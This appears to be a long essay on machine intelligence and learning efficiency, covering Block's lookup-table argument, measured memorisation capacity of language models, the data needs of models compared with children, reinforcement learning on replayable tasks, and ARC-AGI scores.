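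Block thought this machine would have "the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer would have thought of every clever reply it gave. He compared it to a man who seems brilliant because he plays two chess grandmasters at once, but who only passes each one's moves to the other. Block concluded that good answers are not enough to establish intelligence, and that it also matters how a system produces them. He did not require the process to resemble a human one, and would call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours.

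The machine would even seem to learn, because its list includes conversations in which someone gives examples of an invented operation, such as 5 # 2 = 8, then asks for 6 # 10 and gets the right answer. Block considered the objection that a list written last year could not cover this week's news, and replied that an intelligent person may not know the news either. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the machine's use of language, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

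### What the count rules out

If a conversation lasts 100 words and there are 10 sensible choices for each word, there are 10^100 possible conversations. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so to store them all, each atom would have to hold 10^20 conversations.

Block also described a smaller version, a branching tree with only one reply to each remark, so only the judge's words add branches. If the judge supplies half of the 100 words, there are 10^50 branches, about as many as there are atoms in the Earth. But a 200-word conversation brings the number back to 10^100, so the same amount of storage only allows a conversation twice as long.

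Stuart Shieber's *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) uses this growth to defend the Turing test, which a machine passes if judges cannot tell it from a person in conversation. Shieber accepts that Block's machine is logically possible, so passing the test cannot prove intelligence with certainty, but he argues that it can give statistical proof, on very weak assumptions about what could physically exist. If a machine had stored 10^30 of the 10^100 conversations, a judge who chose one at random would pick a stored one with a probability of 10^-70. Shieber estimated that even a store the size of the observable universe would cover less than a minute of conversation. He stated his conclusion in the title of a later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Alan Turing himself expected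 a storage capacity of only about 10^9 to be enough.

The argument works only if the judge is unpredictable, because many real conversations follow familiar lines and a modest store of stock replies could handle them. With an unpredictable judge, the argument rules out a table with one entry per conversation. A system that keeps replying sensibly must compress, which means reusing the same stored material in many conversations.

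However, compression can be very simple. A sentence template with 10 gaps and 10 possible words for each stores about 100 words and produces 10^10 sentences. Block mentions a program by Joseph Weizenbaum, about 200 lines long, that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words such as "father". It could reply to anything a user typed, though it rarely fooled a determined questioner for long. Even a system that compresses very well, such as a pocket calculator, may be unable to learn.

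Shieber's argument therefore shows that a system compresses, but not how broadly it can learn. He claims only to have answered Block's objection, and says that another argument against the test might still succeed. His argument also does not refute the view that scaling only adds stored patterns, because Chollet, who compares a language model to a database of small programs, already assumes that each program serves many requests.

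### Measuring what a network can hold

To find out how much a real network can store, researchers train it on random data, which contains no rules to discover. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used this method:

1. Software draws sequences of 64 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. It takes 11 bits to specify each token, because 2^11 = 2,048, so a sequence takes 704 bits.
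2. A network trains on a set of these sequences.
3. The researchers calculate how many bits someone who had the trained network would still need to reconstruct each sequence. This is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the network gives to it.
4. They subtract that number from 704. If 104 bits are still needed, the network has stored 600.
5. They repeat the experiment with larger sets until the total stored stops rising. The highest total is the network's capacity.

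The networks had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters and stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. One with 6.9 million parameters held about 25 million bits, equal to some 36,000 complete sequences. Doubling the computer memory used for each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the best way to store the data.

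Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual information networks can store. They invented up to 20 million people and described each one's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer in varied English sentences. Each person's details carry about 48 bits, including 16 for the birth date. The researchers counted only the words that state the facts. In the main experiments, networks with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and none stored more than 2.3. If each fact appeared only 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. After further training, the networks could answer questions about these people, so they had stored usable facts and not just sentences.

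Most later measurements have been below 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same general method to random labels and got about 0.78 bits. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured 2 bits, again as a lower bound, for a small set of weights added to a finished model. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, found between 0.5 and 1 bit with random strings of zeros and ones. They counted a string only if the network predicted at least 90% of its digits correctly. Some strings also appeared far more often than others.

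Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, question whether capacity rises in proportion to size. They trained networks on random three-part facts, such as "Paris, capital of, France", and searched for the smallest network that could learn each set perfectly. The number of parameters in the network's layers grew much more slowly than the number of facts. But each person or place also had its own row in a separate table of numbers, and that table grew with the number of facts. For the largest set, 49,920 facts, the layers had only 4,617 parameters, while the table had about 316,000. Those facts carry about 700,000 bits, so the whole network, including the table, stored about 2.2 bits per parameter, which is close to Allen-Zhu and Li's result.

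| Study | What the networks stored | Largest network | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | about 20 million parameters | about 3.6 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts seen 1,000 times | 500 million | about 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts seen 100 times | 500 million | about 1 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, larger sets | about 320,000 | 2.0 to 2.2 |
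| Nguyen and colleagues | Random zeros and ones | 57 million (one-layer networks) | 0.5 to 1 |

The number of bits a network stores per parameter thus depends on the material, how often the network sees it, and what counts as stored. A few bits is still a reasonable guide, and 3.6 is a generous one.

### More text than room

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters can hold 3.6 trillion bits. If it trains on 15 trillion tokens and each token carries 2.5 bits after ideal compression, the training text contains about 37 trillion bits, roughly ten times as much as the model can hold.

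The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Capacity per parameter stays the same in models thousands of times larger than any that researchers have measured this way.
- All the parameters count. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, but Allen-Zhu and Li found that a network of this kind lost little capacity. It used 8.8% of its parameters at a time and stored about three quarters as much as an ordinary network of the same total size.
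- Ideal compression leaves 2.5 bits per token. The scaling-law fits suggest something similar. They put the loss of a perfect predictor at 1.69 to 1.82, which is 2.4 to 2.6 bits in base-2 logarithms.
- The text does not repeat itself. Copies of a passage would add almost nothing to the total, so a collection full of duplicates would contain fewer bits.

The conclusion does not depend heavily on the first assumption. If each parameter takes up 16 bits, the whole model is only 16 trillion bits long, so it could not hold 37 trillion. Morris and colleagues mention a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, that also trained on 15 trillion tokens. Under the first assumption, it could hold less than a thousandth of the text's information.

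A model in this position has to find regularities, drop detail, or both. If it found no regularities, it would need almost 17 bits to specify each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, or about 250 trillion bits for the whole text. Every regularity that helps predict the next token reduces that total, but the figure of 37 trillion already assumes that the model has found them all. Those 37 trillion bits describe detail that nothing else in the text predicts, and the model has to drop most of it.

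Repetition strongly affects which details a model retains. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier findings that commercial models can recite much of the first Harry Potter book when given its opening words. A model is much less likely to retain a remark that appears once on an obscure web page. Low-quality text also uses up storage capacity. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, useful facts made up one eighth of the training tokens and each appeared 100 times. The networks stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the low-quality text. Marking the useful text with a special token raised this to about half.

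Developers often compress a finished model by storing each parameter less precisely, which can remove some kinds of detail more than others. *Bits and Memories* (2026) reports that compressing a 410-million-parameter model to 4 bits per parameter removed nearly three quarters of its ability to recite training passages exactly, but less than half of its general ability to predict text. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that heavily compressed small models still wrote rare words that they could no longer define. A model can therefore sound well informed about a subject after losing much of what it had stored about it.

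### Why rules are cheap to store

Addition shows how much space a rule can save. A table of all sums of two numbers below a million would take 21 trillion bits at about 21 bits an entry, or almost six trillion parameters at 3.6 bits each. The procedure taught in school requires storing only the one-digit sums, which take about 425 bits, and the instructions for carrying.

Unrelated facts offer no such saving. The birth dates of a million invented people take 16 million bits to store if every date is equally likely, because knowing 999,999 of them does not help predict the last. Real facts are often partly predictable from one another. A person's nationality makes some birthplaces more likely than others, but it does not determine the street where they were born.

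Basareh and colleagues tested whether networks take advantage of this difference. In one set of facts, relations worked in both directions, so that if Ann is Ben's sibling, then Ben is Ann's. In another, some facts followed from two others, as when a mother's mother is a grandmother. With 360 or more facts, both sets fitted into smaller networks than the same number of random facts when the researchers tuned many settings of the training procedure. When they tuned only two, the regular facts needed networks as large as the random ones did. Training may therefore fail to find a rule that would save space.

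Morris and colleagues think that running out of room pushes a network towards general patterns, because it then has to use the same stored information for several examples. In their experiments with real text, networks stored particular passages until they were full, and their predictions on new text began to improve only after that. They connect this with grokking, the late shift from stored answers to a rule.

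Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, found the opposite order. They invented a language with 60 words in six classes of ten. Each sentence has one word from each class, and the classes appear in one of two sequences. Specifying a sentence takes 35.4 bits without knowledge of the grammar, and 20.9 bits for someone who knows the grammar but has not memorised any sentences. A network that needs fewer than 20.9 bits per training sentence must have memorised something about those sentences.

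At first the number of bits fell towards 20.9 for both training sentences and new ones, so the networks were learning the grammar. The smallest network stayed there. With more training, the larger ones went below 20.9 on the training sentences and got worse on new ones, which means they were now memorising at the expense of the grammar.

The two studies disagree about which comes first, but in both, limited capacity favoured general patterns. Similarly, Pham's wider image generators needed more data before they stopped producing copies. These results give some support to Sutskever's compression argument, but they do not show how general a model's shorter descriptions are, because a model can also save space by reusing a common phrase or a rule of thumb that works only near familiar cases.

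If the training text stays the same, a larger model is under less pressure to find regularities, although Huang and colleagues found that larger models were better at learning rare tasks. Developers usually increase the data along with the model, which maintains that pressure.

### Looking things up instead

Many assistants can search the web or a company's files while answering, so they do not have to hold every fact in their weights. Software turns the user's question into a search, finds relevant passages and places them in the context window, and the model writes its answer from them. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

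Looking facts up works best for those that are rare or change often, which training stores least well. Wikidata is a public database of facts about people, places and things. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise all of it in 100 passes through the data. Basareh and colleagues think longer training would reduce that number. Either way, an assistant that can search the database needs to store almost none of it, and a correction to an entry takes effect without retraining.

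A library does not make Block's machine more feasible, because Shieber's argument applies to the model and its library together, and even 10^20 documents would be tiny beside 10^100 conversations. The assistant still has to work out what to look for, judge whether a passage answers the question and combine it with others. Suppose a user asks who Ann's grandmother was, and the documents only name each person's mother. The assistant has to find Ann's mother, then search again for that woman's mother. The model has to plan how to use the two facts the documents supply. Long passages also use up the context window, and keeping more text in it takes more computer memory.

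Retrieval also makes it harder to tell how much the assistant contributed to a good answer. An assistant that copies a solution from a web page resembles Block's chess player, who only passed on other people's moves, but one that finds a textbook method and correctly adapts it to a new problem has added something that was not in the textbook. A fair test of learning should therefore give every system the same library or use a task that no library covers.

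### The brain's storage

People sometimes compare the size of a model with the storage capacity of the brain, but estimates of that capacity can differ by a factor of more than a million. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from memory experiments that an adult retains about 10^9 bits. Other estimates start from the number of synapses, the connections between nerve cells, of which the brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues measured synapses in part of a rat's brain and concluded that each could store about 4.7 bits. If human synapses are similar, the human brain could store about 5 × 10^14 to 5 × 10^15 bits.

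The model with 10^12 parameters can store 3.6 × 10^12 bits, which is about 3,600 times Landauer's estimate but between a thousandth and a hundredth of the anatomical one. Much of the gap between the two estimates exists because they measure different things. Landauer estimated what people can be shown to remember, and his figure may miss much of what goes into a skill such as catching a ball. The anatomical figure is closer to a limit on what the connections could hold. Language models have a similar but smaller gap, since a parameter that takes up 16 bits of computer memory stores about 3.6 bits of information.

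Even if a brain and a model had the same capacity, they might not learn equally well. Nguyen and colleagues showed that a network's learning speed can change while its size stays the same. They trained networks on one set of random strings, then replaced it with a new set. The networks memorised the new strings much faster than the first ones, but forgot the first set in the process. The largest one-layer network could memorise some new strings after seeing them once.

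Random strings have nothing in common that could help predict the next one, so the networks must have become better at storing in general, even though their number of parameters had not changed. Part of each network had learned to pass a clear description of each string to another part, which could then store the string more easily.

Memorising a string after one presentation differs from finding a rule from a few examples. Suppose a user teaches the # operation to two systems that can each store 10^12 bits. One might need three examples and the other 10,000, and we couldn't tell from their capacity which would need more.

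## How much data and computation wider coverage takes

A person who meets an unfamiliar form, tool or rule at work usually learns it from a few examples. Developers can instead train an assistant on such things beforehand. If they could do this for everything the assistant will ever encounter, it would hardly matter whether it was a general learner. The data and computation required depend on how many different things there are to cover and how many examples of each the model needs.

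### The long tail

Most facts and situations are rare. In ordinary text, the most common word appears roughly twice as often as the second most common and ten times as often as the tenth. If a million facts followed the same pattern, the thousand most common would account for about half of all mentions. A collection of text with 1.4 million mentions would include the thousandth most common fact about 100 times. Including the millionth as often would take 1.4 billion mentions, and much of the added text would repeat facts already well covered.

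Work has a long tail of rare cases too. A tax adviser may see thousands of ordinary returns for each one that involves a houseboat inherited from a relative abroad. No single rare case is worth preparing for, but an assistant with millions of users will get one of them every day.

### How many examples a rare concept takes

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) found that models that link images with text recognised a concept more accurately when it had appeared more often in their training data. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of frequency, so equal gains required multiplying the number of examples. If every tenfold increase added 10 points, for example, going from 40% to 70% would take a thousand times as many. The models did significantly worse on concepts that never appeared in the data. The result is a correlation, though, and common things may also be easier to recognise.

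An example may teach more to a model that already knows a lot. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) tested this in two training runs of 7-billion-parameter models. Researchers withheld particular facts and whole subjects from training, then measured how much text copies of the model from different stages needed to learn the missing material. The last copies learned the facts with 1.8% and 1.1% of the tokens that an untrained network needed. Three earlier copies never reached the required level in either run.

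Much of the saving came from related knowledge. The last copy needed 12 times as many tokens to learn randomly assigned capitals as to learn the true ones, while an untrained network needed only 1.3 times as many. These figures imply that the last copy still learned the random pairs with between a tenth and a sixth of the tokens that the untrained network needed, so it seems to have also become better at learning facts that didn't fit what it had already learned.

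The researchers also cut documents about Rust, a programming language, to 3% of their usual share. The resulting model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, against 76% for a model with the full data. With further training on the full data, it closed half of that gap using 2.1% of the tokens the other model had needed to reach the same accuracy. But at that point only 18% of its attempts at Rust functions compiled, against 45% for the other model. After more training, equal to 13% of its training tokens, 37% compiled, against 41% for the other model. The model thus recovered Rust vocabulary sooner than the ability to write working code. Of 12 smaller models that had missed a whole subject, 11 closed half the gap with 1.9 to 7.5% of the usual tokens, and the larger ones did not need a smaller share.

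These results suggest that new subjects can take less training than earlier ones, since general training made later learning up to about 90 times more efficient. But a new task can still require many examples. Developers often teach a finished model another task by fine-tuning it, which means training it on examples of that task. In the experiments in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025), performance on many tasks had levelled off by 5,000 examples. A developer can easily collect that many examples of a task that every bank performs, but there may never have been 5,000 cases involving inherited houseboats.

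### A reported ceiling

Developers might also try to cover the long tail with larger models, since Huang and colleagues found that larger networks learned rarer tasks. Marín (2025), in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, reported that size did not help with some kinds of question. He tested OPT and Pythia, two open model families, at sizes from 70 million to 30 billion parameters. On 250 mathematics questions from MMLU, accuracy stayed between 19.2 and 20.4% at every size, although the loss fell by 31%. Accuracy rose from 2.4 to 31% on arithmetic but stayed around 60% on recognising paraphrased questions. Marín concluded that these families gain little on knowledge-intensive tasks from growing beyond one or two billion parameters.

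The evidence for a ceiling is weak even for these models. Each MMLU question has four options, so guessing should score 25%. Scores near 20% at every size may come from a scoring fault or a tendency to pick certain options whatever the question. In another experiment in the same paper, two of the OPT models started at 44% and 50% on MMLU, and the difference is not explained. University algebra questions also test more than stored knowledge.

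Marín ran the experiments in January 2024 and writes that they document limits of specific implementations, not of the whole approach. Chinchilla scored far higher on the full MMLU, so the result cannot be a general limit on language models. It is also weak evidence about current assistants, but it illustrates that a model's average error can fall without any gain on a particular kind of question.

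### Words heard and tokens read

Language offers the easiest comparison between how much experience people and models need, though estimates of how many words people encounter vary widely. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, gives 30 to 40 million words as an approximate upper bound by age three. For 13-year-olds, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses 50 to 200 million, while *Once Upon a Time* (2025) estimates 100 million to a billion. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites about 350 million by college age. Frank's blog, Babies Learning Language, estimates 20 million to 300 million by age 20, with reading included in the higher figure. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes 2,000 words an hour and gets 200 million by adulthood.

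The essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* lists open models trained on 15 to 40 trillion tokens. The table compares each estimate with 40 trillion tokens, or about 30 trillion words.

| Source | Age | Words heard or read | How many times more the model reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 3 | at most 30 to 40 million | at least 750,000 to 1 million |
| *Reading Without a Reader* | 13 | 50 to 200 million | 150,000 to 600,000 |
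| *Once Upon a Time* | 13 | 100 million to 1 billion | 30,000 to 300,000 |
| *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* | college age | about 350 million | about 86,000 |
| Dwarkesh Podcast | adulthood | about 200 million | about 150,000 |
| Babies Learning Language | 20 | 20 to 300 million | 100,000 to 1.5 million |

Patel's claim that models are a millionth as sample-efficient as people therefore fits toddlers better than adults. Most of these estimates give a ratio of roughly 100,000 for adults. Patel's own figures, including 10 to 100 trillion tokens for a model, give a ratio between 50,000 and 500,000, which he rounds up to nearly a million.

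But these ratios compare amounts of text, and a model trained on 30 trillion words also covers far more subjects than any person does. A fair comparison of sample efficiency has to count the words each needs to learn the same skill. Toddlers begin to produce recognisable sentences after 10 to 30 million words, according to Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford. *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him as saying that if you train GPT-2 on 30 million words, "you get a nonsense generator ...".

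The gap is smaller for grammar than for knowledge of the world. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* describes a competition of that name in which teams train models on only 10 million or 100 million words, which can be enough to learn a good deal of syntax. *Baby Scale* (2026) tested models trained on transcripts of what individual children heard between the ages of 6 and 36 months. With more text, the models' grammar improved acceptably, but their grasp of meaning and facts about the world improved less than that of models trained on synthetic text.

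Frank's 2026 study suggests that children also get better at learning as they get older. He used parents' reports of which words 1,841 children could say, in English, Norwegian and Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to age raised to a power, κ. If every hour of speech counted equally, κ would be 1, and the odds would double between 12 and 24 months. The fitted values were between 10.6 and 13.3. At 10.6, the odds rise about 1,550-fold over the same year, so a child needs to hear later words far fewer times. For GPT-2 models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children, κ was close to 1.

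Some of the children's acceleration may come from maturing brains and clearer speech, because parents can only report the words that a child says. The GPT-2 models were also small and trained on little text. In the experiments with 7-billion-parameter models, later copies of a model did need fewer tokens to learn a new fact. Language models may therefore also learn to learn, but only after reading far more than a child hears.

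### Why the estimates disagree

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel doubts that a head start from evolution explains the gap, because the genome is too small to contain a trained network. Its roughly 3 billion letters take up less than a gigabyte at two bits each, while a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely supplied good settings for learning, such as what the brain finds rewarding. A head start would also not explain why models need so much data for each additional skill, when an educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred teachers.

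What people learn in childhood also makes later tasks easier. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple video game. With the main visual cues hidden, people took over 20 minutes to finish a game that had taken them less than two, and they explored almost at random. Much of their usual speed had come from knowing what ladders, keys and monsters do.

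If sensory input is counted, children receive more data than models do. Yann LeCun estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old's eyes had taken in 57 times as much data as a dataset of 10 trillion tokens. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* corrects this estimate using measurements from guinea pigs, which suggest that each optic nerve fibre carries about 10 bits a second instead of 80. Over 12 years, that still comes to about 2.4 × 10^15 bits, or 15 times the information in 40 trillion tokens at 4 bits each.

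However, much of what people see is repetitive. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) argues that the raw rate therefore means little, since someone who sits in a room looking at a screen receives an almost unchanging picture. Patel adds that blind and deaf people are as generally intelligent as everyone else, although they miss much of this data. Giving models similar data also doesn't close the gap by itself. DonanımHaber's *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil* reports that leading models did worse than expected on about 1,000 hours of video from cameras worn on young children's heads.

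Size is another possible explanation, because larger models need less data to reach the same loss. Patel puts the human brain at 100 trillion synapses and frontier models at about 5 trillion parameters. But the Chinchilla formula implies a limit to how much size can help. In a model trained like Chinchilla, the size and data terms are about equal, so with unlimited parameters the data term could double without raising the loss. Under the corrected fit, the network would then need about a seventh of the text. Patel uses the original constants and gets about a tenth. Both reductions are tiny compared with a 100,000-fold gap. However, researchers fitted the formula to much smaller networks, with much more data per parameter than a brain receives.

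In the comments on the essay, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving practice with a company's entire driving record, because the teenager also has years of other experience. But he argues that no known algorithm could explore virtual worlds, watch videos and read for the equivalent of 18 years, then learn to drive in 30 hours. The essay's author thinks there is a 60% chance that, given about two years of varied driving experience, a much larger version of an existing method could learn to drive as well as a person, but that is still far more practice than the teenager's 30 hours.

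### Whether the gap is shrinking

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether assistants learn more from each token than they used to. Frank (2023) noted that many companies keep the size of their training sets secret. He put the training set of OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, at 500 billion tokens. The largest open collection mentioned in the 2026 essay is 80 times as big. This growth does not show that models now learn less from each token, because newer models can also do much more. Patel sees little clear progress in sample efficiency during training and credits most of the improvement to more and better data.

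Published estimates of progress in training methods mostly measure the compute needed to reach a given performance. A widely used estimate is that this fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the main innovations on small models and reviewed others, but could account for less than a hundredfold reduction at that scale. Most of the 22,000-fold reduction came from methods that work better the more compute a developer uses. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) splits a 6,930-fold gain into a factor of 2,700 that depends on scale and a factor of 2.6 that doesn't. Large laboratories can therefore reach the same performance with far less compute than before, but these figures don't show whether their models need fewer examples.

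Research on learning from limited experience gives more reason for optimism. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 program, beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari video games after about two hours of play on each. It learns to predict what its actions will do and uses those predictions to plan, so it learns more from each real move. It did very badly on some games where rewards are rare, such as Private Eye, where it scored 100 and people scored about 70,000. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that methods of this kind can close much of the gap, but that most of them do so by using more compute on each real example.

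### When the text runs out

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, forecast that training sets would grow to about the size of the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. This could happen slightly earlier if developers train models on more text than is optimal for the models' size. Developers can still repeat text after that. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, up to four passes over the same data work almost as well as the same amount of new text.

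They can also use synthetic data, meaning text or tasks that software generates. The essay describes a method that trains a model on pairs of related documents, then has it write new documents to accompany existing ones. In tests on models with 3 billion and 6 billion parameters, the method achieved up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering expected from 20 times as much original text.

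Synthetic data can be useful without containing facts. In another experiment, researchers first trained a network on patterns that simple rules produced on a grid, with a different rule for each pattern. To predict the next step, the network had to work out the rule from the steps it had seen. About 160 million tokens of these patterns made later training on ordinary text, mathematics or code 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. Starting with 1.6 billion tokens of web text instead helped less. This is encouraging evidence that training can teach a model to learn, though the speed-up is small compared with the gap between models and people.

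Synthetic data cannot supply facts that its source lacks. A model that can describe a thousand people in many ways still cannot work out the birth date of someone it has never read about. It needs a source of new information outside itself, such as a database, an experiment or a program that checks answers. In some cases, the rules of a game are enough. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained one program on small-board Go games by 100 top players and another only by trial and reward. The second program won every game against the first.

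Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that reinforcement learning can already produce data better than any human's, and that models could produce better examples by thinking for longer. Patel also describes reinforcement learning as a way to make synthetic data, because a checker picks out the good attempts for the model to learn from. This works only if the model already succeeds occasionally. A model that solves a task once in a thousand attempts produces about one good example per thousand, but at one in a billion it will probably never produce any.

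Developers therefore also pay people for examples. Patel found job listings for specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers who write realistic reviews of company mergers. He estimates that teaching each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. That may be worth paying for when the skill is common office work, but nobody could hire hundreds of experts for every rare situation.

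### Tasks that can be replayed

Reinforcement learning needs many attempts partly because each result contains little information. A pass or fail gives at most one bit, however long the attempt. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, a result gives about 0.08 bits on average. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that a model learns less than one bit per 10,000 tokens from the longest chains of reasoning. In pre-training, by contrast, the model gets feedback on every token.

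Laboratories make up for this by having a model repeat the same task, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that a task therefore has to be "grindable" as well as checkable. A task is grindable if a developer can run many attempts in parallel from exactly the same starting point. Programming meets both conditions because a computer can copy a software project and run its tests.

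Tasks on ordinary websites are easy to check but hard for a model to practise repeatedly. A program can easily confirm that an order went through, but Amazon would block a thousand copies of a model practising on its checkout page. Developers can build imitations of common websites and applications, but this currently takes a lot of work. Patel thinks the difficulty of practising partly explains why models have improved more slowly at using computers than at programming. He also mentions that good visual data is scarcer in pre-training and that video fills the context window quickly. He expects rapid progress if models learn to build accurate imitations themselves.

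Court cases and businesses are harder still. A court may take years to decide who won, and a lawyer cannot argue the same case repeatedly before the same judge to see which argument made the difference. A business owner cannot repeat last spring with different prices and the same customers. A developer could simulate either one, but the simulation would only be as good as its assumptions about judges or customers. To learn such work from real experience, a model would have to learn from a few long, ambiguous attempts, where low sample efficiency is the biggest problem.

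The laboratories hope that practice on replayable tasks will improve performance on tasks that cannot be replayed. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) put related questions to several researchers in September, and their answers are informed opinions rather than measurements. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, said that this kind of generalisation already happens. He thought it possible, though unlikely, that models would become extremely good at everything people turn into a test or training environment and still struggle with other tasks. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, expected weak judgement in some areas to keep holding models back.

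Han and colleagues measured a form of transfer in models from 2024. They gave six models simple tasks, such as sorting five items, in two obscure programming languages and supplied the full rules of each. The models averaged 12% in one language and 29% in the other, although the same tasks are easy in Python. OpenAI's o1, the only one with extensive reinforcement learning for reasoning, did far better than the others in the first language, but it sorted the items correctly only 1% of the time, even after seeing ten examples. This suggests that o1's practice carried over somewhat, but o1 is much weaker than today's models. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games is newer evidence of transfer, but a developer can replay those games too.

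### Paying for a skill or for an answer

Training for a task costs the same however often people use the result. Suppose a developer spends $1 million on examples and practice for one task. That comes to one cent per use if people use the result 100 million times, but $5,000 per use if they use it 200 times, and hiring a person may then be cheaper. Patel accepts that laboratories can make a lot of money from common tasks while their models remain very inefficient learners. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* likewise argues that models could automate many jobs even if they always needed 100 times as much data as people. Patel still expects more demand for human software engineers in 2028 than in 2026, partly because their work often involves problems unlike those in the training data.

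For a rare task, a developer can use more compute when the model answers, instead of during training. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, and a checker can recognise a correct solution. In a hundred attempts, the model would find at least one correct solution 99.4% of the time. Without a checker, it would have to choose among a hundred answers, about 95 of them wrong. If its chance per attempt were one in a million, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would still be only about one in 10,000.

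OpenAI's ten mathematical results of August 2026 show that roughly $2,000 of inference compute, either in total or per solution, can solve mathematics problems when the model already has suitable methods. A mathematics problem normally includes all the facts its solution depends on, but reasoning alone cannot reveal a supplier's unpublished prices or an unwritten office rule. The assistant has to look these up, ask someone, or try something and observe the result.

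An assistant also has to use inference compute again for every answer. In one set of tests, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, let o3 use about 16 million tokens per task, and o3 completed half of the tasks that take people about an hour and a half. An assistant that used that many tokens every week to work out the same firm's filing rules would use more than 800 million in a year, while a new employee would have to work them out only once.

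## Learning an unfamiliar task while in use

Developers cannot train an assistant for every rare task in advance, so it has to learn some tasks while people are using it. The best-known measure of this ability is ARC-AGI, a series of three tests based on Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient skill acquisition. Each test contains problems the system has not seen and provides very little information about them. Language models once scored close to zero on all three, and the best systems now score above 90%. Researchers disagree about how much of that improvement comes from learning during the test and how much from preparation for it.

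### Puzzles with a few examples

The first two tests consist of puzzles on grids of coloured cells. According to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), a grid has at most 30 by 30 cells in ten possible colours. Each puzzle usually has two to six pairs of grids that demonstrate an unstated rule. The solver then has to apply the rule to one more grid.

Suppose the first pair shows a red shape of five cells and a blue shape of three, and the answer contains only the red one. The second pair shows a green shape of six cells and a red shape of two, and the answer contains only the green one. "Keep the red shape" fits the first pair but not the second, while "keep the largest shape" fits both. If the last grid contains a red shape of three cells and a blue shape of seven, the right answer contains only the blue one. The solver has two attempts to get every cell right, and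 the next puzzle has a different rule.

ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has the same format but more complex rules. A solver might have to find the largest shape and recolour it according to how many holes it has. The organisers' technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), says a study found that people can solve every task without prior training.

ARC Prize publishes some puzzles for practice and hides the rest. It tests commercial models on "semi-private" puzzles, which the companies' computers receive during the test. It keeps a fully private set for an annual contest, in which entries run without internet access. Hiding the puzzles prevents a model from memorising the answers, but developers can still generate thousands of similar puzzles for practice.

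GPT-3 solved none of the first test's puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024, although the laboratories had greatly increased their training compute in between. OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much compute on the puzzles. Systems using less compute also improved, and the best contest score rose from 33% to 55.5% during 2024. ARC Prize (2024) reported with surprise that scores followed a similar course on a separate leaderboard, which allowed large commercial models and 1,000 times the compute.

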